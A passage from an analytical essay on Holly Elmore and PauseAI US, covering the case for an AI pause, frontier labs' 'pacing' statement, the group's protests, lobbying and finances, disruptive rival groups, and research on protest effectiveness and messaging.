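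A very long pause would also be dangerous because of the power needed to enforce it. As powerful models need less computing, enforcement has to cover smaller and smaller machines. Alexander joked that governments would eventually restrict people to MS-DOS computers from 1990, and then to punch cards. An authority that could check every computer in the world would have alarming power, even if it were honest at first. This is a strong reason to prefer a pause of several years to one of several decades, and Elmore doesn't seem to take the difference seriously enough. It isn't a decisive objection to pausing, because letting a few companies race to superintelligence could concentrate power at least as badly.

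### What the AI companies have offered

In 2024 Elmore called Anthropic's policy of stopping if tests showed danger "better than nothing", but pointed out that it was not binding and that nobody had explained what the company would do differently after it stopped. Anthropic has since gone back on such promises, as she complained to Shapira.

On 28 July 2026, just after the Hugging Face breach, more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports that they wanted the US government's help building tools to slow AI down if that became necessary. Willison (2026) gives the count as 1,324 and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories are especially worried about AI that speeds up AI research.

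The frontier lab employees who signed the open letter asked for the ability to pace AI development, not for a pause. Daniel Eth, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compares pausing to stepping on the brakes and pacing to not strapping a giant rocket engine to the car. OpenAI endorsed pacing as a company, in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but said it would be needed "at some point in the future". The signatories could get everything they asked for and still build superintelligence, only at a steadier speed. Elmore discussed the letter in *The intensifying slow-AI-down vibe* (Wright, 2026), where the topics included whether it was "too small an ask". By the definition of a pause she has used since 2024, it clearly was too small.

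Speaking for himself, Pachocki has gone further, writing that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes a passage in which he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become "commonplace until shared safety bars are established" and wants governments to make international coordination a top priority. OpenAI's stoppage in July was closer to a pause than anything in the statement, because some training actually stopped. But it covered only part of one company's frontier work, and OpenAI could end it at any time.

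Any company that slows down alone could still let a competitor take the lead. Only a binding agreement like the draft treaties would amount to the pause Elmore wants. The tools the signatories requested could make such an agreement easier to enforce, because governments would need much the same methods to check each other's compliance with a slowdown as with a halt.

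## Protests, lobbying and how public pressure is meant to work

Elmore's plan for getting governments to sign such a treaty starts with small groups of people holding signs outside AI companies. She expects a lawful protest to get into the news and bring in volunteers. The coverage would show that ordinary people object to what the companies are doing, which would make it easier for others to object too. Working at an AI company would then become less admired, and politicians would start to think that voters care.

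In its November funding appeal, PauseAI US (2024) imagined an onlooker asking why there aren't people in the streets if AI is so dangerous. Elmore wants people there, even if very few come at first. She told The Inside View that everything she has organised started small and grew.

Recruitment is the easiest part of this to check, because organisers can count how many people return for a second event. In early 2024 Elmore said her numbers had plateaued. Respectability is harder to measure. One sign would be that people with something to lose repeat the demand, as Abdul El-Sayed did while running for the US Senate. Common Dreams' *Warning AI 'Could Mean the Demise of Humanity,' El-Sayed Backs Development Pause* (2026) covered his statement in September. But the Hugging Face breach and the "Pacing the Frontier" statement had become public that summer, so he had plenty of reasons unrelated to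 protests.

Stigma is meant to influence recruits and employees. Elmore said that OpenAI's staff had a wonderful workplace, enormous pay and everybody's admiration, and that protesters might be able to take away the admiration. She thinks some people she knows there would never have joined if the job had carried a stigma. Candidates turning down offers and citing stigma would be evidence that it works. Her interviewer, Michaël Trazzi, doubted it would, because OpenAI's employees had rallied around Altman when the board fired him in 2023, while the whole world was watching. Elmore conceded that the employees probably wouldn't feel much pressure from her older volunteers.

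Evidence that pressure works on legislators would be an office changing its position after hearing from constituents. PauseAI US expects most of its effect to come from making moderate safety measures easier to pass, even if it never gets a treaty. That is a sensible way to bargain, but it makes the strategy hard to prove wrong, since the group could take some credit for almost any AI law. Humans in Control, another grassroots organisation, is more cautious and says public pressure won't be enough without policy development, diplomacy and work with candidates.

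### The protests so far

Elmore held her first protest on 29 September 2023, outside Meta's office in San Francisco. Twenty-five people came to object to Meta releasing its language models for anyone to download, and the press interest was almost more than she could handle. Her second, in a San Francisco park that October, was one of seven held around the world to ask governments to keep the coming UK summit focused on safety. It got less coverage than she expected. She thought reporters found a dispute with a company easier to follow, and she suspected that many of them already had something they wanted to say about Meta.

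So Elmore went back to protesting at company offices, at OpenAI in February 2024 and at Anthropic, where she scheduled a protest for 22 November that year. Between those dates, PauseAI coordinated protests in thirteen countries, including the United States, ahead of the AI summit in Seoul.

In April 2026 PauseAI US held its own PauseCon in Washington. The announcement, *PauseCon US*, promised the group's "largest demonstration ever", outside the Capitol. In *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a volunteer who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute writes that the protest, their first, did a good job of making participants feel part of something, but that few outsiders took much notice in a city that sees a lot of protests.

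Other groups seem to have run the most visible protests against AI companies in 2026. Trazzi, who had interviewed Elmore two years earlier, helped organise a march on Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called Stop the AI Race. According to Futurism, he called it the biggest AI safety protest in US history. In July, hundreds of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (Hunter, *Photos*, 2026). Another rally took place on 17 September, during Salesforce's annual conference (Torrez, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco*, 2026).

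On 20 October a new organisation called Irreplaceable, started by climate activists, civil rights leaders and trade unions, held walkouts in 50 cities and campuses. KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026) reported a crowd of about two dozen at OpenAI, roughly as many as Elmore had drawn at Meta three years earlier. The larger marches show growth, but hundreds of people is still very few for the Bay Area.

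### The OpenAI protest of February 2024

PauseAI US protests usually combine a "big ask", which is always to pause AI, with a "small ask", a narrower demand taken from the news. The small ask gives reporters a reason to come and the company something it could conceivably do. Elmore has mixed feelings about small asks. She told The Inside View that they felt "very performative" because she knew the company would refuse, and that they hadn't brought her any recruits.

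Elmore began planning the OpenAI protest about six weeks ahead, as a general one. Then OpenAI removed a ban on military uses from its usage policy, and news came out that it was working with the Pentagon. She made this her complaint. During the interview, a listener called Max suggested a matching demand, that OpenAI give up the Pentagon work.

In the same conversation she said several times, wrongly, that OpenAI had changed its charter. The charter states the company's mission and basic principles, so abandoning part of it would have been much more serious. Elmore had quoted the charter while drafting the press release and then started using the word for both documents. Her proofreaders missed the mistake because the sentences still made sense. She says she half convinced herself that OpenAI had broken its founding commitments.

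Elmore said she was horrified when she noticed the mistake. She spent hours finding and correcting copies of the text, adding a note that an earlier version had said "charter". She also told the protesters' group chat that changing a usage policy was a lot less bad than changing a charter. She couldn't reach people who had only seen a flyer. The protest went ahead on 12 February with the military demand still in place.

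That night Mikhail Samin, who had attended, sent her a draft that she read as accusing her of a bait and switch. As she tells it, he thought she should have changed the theme further or cancelled, and he wanted the effective altruism community to have some way to restrain people like her from acting alone. Elmore answered that she had made a stupid mistake and tried hard to fix it, and that PauseAI US was not an effective altruism organisation and didn't need the community's approval. She told him he could publish, and decided that her first employee would check all future communications.

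The mistake looks honest. She made it in a public conversation, where anyone could have corrected her, and she readily admitted that she didn't know why OpenAI had changed its rules or what it was doing for the Pentagon. Trazzi had warned her that it seemed risky to build a protest on so little information, and he was right. Her complaint still held after the correction, because OpenAI had dropped the ban. But a campaign that asks the public to trust it over the AI companies can't make many errors like this without losing that trust, and small asks make them more likely, since the organiser has to learn an unfamiliar story in a few weeks. Elmore was already thinking of holding simpler protests, where people turn up because OpenAI is the leading developer and they want AI paused.

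The small ask itself failed. In June 2025 OpenAI won a US defence contract worth up to $200 million.

### Local groups, lobbying and money

For the first half of 2025, PauseAI US planned a protest every quarter, flyering and a social event every month, and at least two lobbying events. It budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries, about $24,000 for running costs and at most $15,000 for events, or just under $300,000 altogether. Its three full-time employees were Elmore; Lee Green, who ran operations; and De Simone, who lobbied in Washington.

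PauseAI US nearly ran out of money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which funds AI safety work and had supported the group before, gave it nothing in the fund's main 2024 round, and Elmore had only enough to last until the end of the year. Her appeal raised $100,000, $90,000 of it from one donor. Lucidodata, which republishes tax filings, lists revenue of $288,000 and spending of $249,000 for 2024. In May 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a $200,000 grant to PauseAI US, about two-thirds of a year's budget at the 2025 rate.

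According to PauseAI, AI lobbyists have announced plans to spend over $100 million fighting regulation, more than 300 times what PauseAI US budgeted for 2025. Gates (2026) argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups are very underfunded even compared with the rest of AI safety. Gates founded Humans in Control, so this is an insider's view.

De Simone came from state environmental campaigns, where he helped pass a clean energy bill in Massachusetts and a pollinator bill in California. By November 2024 he had spoken to 16 congressional offices and found that many had never heard of the risk of losing control of AI. He tells them to think of superintelligence as a "doomsday device" rather than a weapon. The distinction matters because Congress would want to have a weapon before China does.

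At PauseCon he arranged meetings for at least sixty volunteers, some from as far away as Boise and Anchorage. They asked for a treaty and for public statements about extinction risk. The moderate option was support for an existing Senate bill on testing AI. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* says the meetings seemed to go fairly well, but that it was hard to tell because congressional staff are paid to be friendly.

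PauseAI US's donation page now lists 194 meetings with lawmakers, more than 5,000 calls and emails, and over 50 local groups founded in 25 states. The volunteers who lead these groups work five to ten hours a week. At the time of PauseCon, PauseAI US had about 30 groups and aimed to have about 75 by the end of the year, so the count of over 50 may include some that have stopped meeting.

These figures all measure effort, and the closest thing to a result is the group's statement that 500 of its supporters' calls went towards "successfully preventing" Congress from overriding state AI laws. The Senate rejected one such attempt 99 to 1 in July 2025. If the calls were about that vote, they averaged about five per senator. Governors and attorneys general from both parties were also objecting. The calls may have helped, but the Senate would almost certainly have voted the same way without them.

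### Why PauseAI US avoids disruption

PauseAI US tells its volunteers to be non-violent and to follow the law scrupulously. Elmore doesn't think disruption is always wrong, but she rules it out for PauseAI because it was one of the first groups in the field and she wants people to be able to trust it. She would be happy for a different organisation to do stunts. When she worked on animal causes, people told her that being vegetarian was fine as long as she wasn't like PETA, the animal rights group known for shocking publicity. She thinks PETA had changed what those people considered acceptable without their noticing.

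Stop AI, a San Francisco group, is much closer to the PETA role. Its members had chained themselves up at OpenAI before one of its founders, Guido Reichstadter, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic in September 2025. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* (2025) reported that three men were taking part by mid-month. One of them, Trazzi, was striking outside Google DeepMind in London. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, he asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to promise to halt frontier development if all the other major companies did.

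Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes. UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) reports that the strikes got plenty of press but no response from either company. In the discussion of *Hunger strike in front of Anthropic*, one supporter argued that Anthropic was a good target because so many of its employees care about safety and would argue about the hunger striker outside. This reasoning is the same as Elmore's idea about stigma, but the tactic is much more extreme.

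Disruptive protest became more common in 2026. On 10 August, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). Four days later, demonstrators in pink "AI agent" vests walked into OpenAI's lobby in Bellevue, near Seattle, with balloons and a song for "Rogue Day" (Bishop, 2026, *Protesters dressed as rogue AI agents target OpenAI in Bellevue*). On 2 December, Elliot Callender, 22, reached the tenth day of another hunger strike outside Anthropic.

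Pho (2026), in *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, finds that AI safety advocates call the problem urgent but few of them want drastic measures. This is a fair challenge, because someone who thinks a company may soon kill everyone, and responds with a letter-writing workshop, can seem not to quite believe it. The best answer is that PauseAI US needs meetings with politicians from both parties and volunteers who can't risk an arrest, and it would lose many of those meetings and volunteers if it started occupying offices.

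### What research on protest can show

Big protests usually happen where a cause is already popular, so a change in votes or laws after a protest doesn't prove that the protest caused it. Madestam, Shoag, Veuger and colleagues (2013) addressed this problem in *Do Political Protests Matter?* by studying the rallies that the Tea Party, a conservative movement against taxes and government spending, held across the United States on 15 April 2009. They compared counties where it rained that day with counties that were just as likely to get rain but stayed dry.

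More people turned out for the Tea Party rallies where it was dry. Those places later had stronger local Tea Party organisations and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterms, and their representatives voted more conservatively in Congress. Each extra protester seems to have produced well over one extra Republican vote. The method is valid only if the rain affected politics solely through the rallies, which is plausible for a single day's weather.

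This finding is encouraging for Elmore, but the Tea Party had hundreds of thousands of people at its rallies and a major party ready to receive their votes. PauseAI US draws dozens of people to its protests and seeks support from both parties. The finding also supports her local groups more than her protests at company offices, because a crowd in San Francisco puts little pressure on a representative from Ohio. Irreplaceable's walkouts in 50 cities were closer to the Tea Party's approach, though a couple of dozen people per city would probably be too few for anyone to detect an effect.

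PauseAI US also relies on the "radical flank effect", in which a more extreme group makes a moderate one look reasonable. It says its blunt demand for a pause makes the requests of more cautious lobbyists seem safer. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments with 2,772 participants (*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, 2022). Participants read about moderate and radical factions within the animal rights and climate movements. They supported the moderate faction more when the other faction used radical tactics, because the moderates looked less radical by comparison.

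But a radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have that effect. PauseAI US has a fairly radical demand and mild tactics, so the experiments give little support to its claim that it helps the cautious lobbyists. They suggest instead that Stop AI may be helping PauseAI US, but only if people can tell the groups apart, as the participants could. Someone who sees a headline about arrested AI protesters may not know that PauseAI US wasn't involved.

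### Which message to lead with

Campaigners also disagree about whether to lead with extinction or with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs and chatbots that hurt children. Sherman and the campaigner Max Winga argued about this in Brussels in March 2026. Leading with visible harms may make people care about AI sooner. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, says that careful AI development "isn't yet extremely important" to most people, but their jobs and children already are. One organiser at PauseCon described passers-by grabbing a petition as soon as they heard it was against AI.

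People who join over other issues haven't necessarily agreed to a pause. At Irreplaceable's protest outside OpenAI, one sign read "Water For People, Not Data Centers". A company could satisfy that protester by cooling its data centres differently while still working towards superintelligence. Leading with the risk of extinction brings in fewer people, but they are more likely to stay involved until the companies stop.

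Elmore tries to avoid choosing between extinction and smaller harms as the reason for a pause. When a sceptic about extinction asked in 2024 what PauseAI US could offer people like them, the group replied that it was a coalition of people who want a pause "for whatever reason they may have", and listed artists, actors worried about digital copies of themselves, and climate activists. Elmore's own main fear is extinction, but she told The Inside View that she doesn't usually rest her case on it when talking to the public. Instead she says that companies are building something powerful that they can't control, which most people find bad enough. In Congress, though, her volunteers talk about extinction directly. This seems a good compromise, because legislators need to know why people want a treaty, and a treaty would be an odd remedy for most of the smaller harms.

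Sherman has since moved further from Elmore on strategy. He now thinks that laws and treaties won't be enough, and that campaigners have to make unsafe AI bad for business. Elmore told The Inside View in 2024 that democratic government was the only thing she would endorse to stop AI progress unilaterally. Her position is stronger if the goal is a worldwide halt, because a boycott or a frightened insurer would slow down only some companies.

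Their practical plans overlap more than that suggests. Making OpenAI a less attractive place to work would raise its costs. In 2024 PauseAI US was also working with the legal scholar Gabriel Weil on a California ballot measure for strict liability, under which an AI company would pay for the harm it caused even if it had been careful. The group also hoped to sue AI companies. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability can help only if smaller accidents cost companies enough to make them slow down before a large one.
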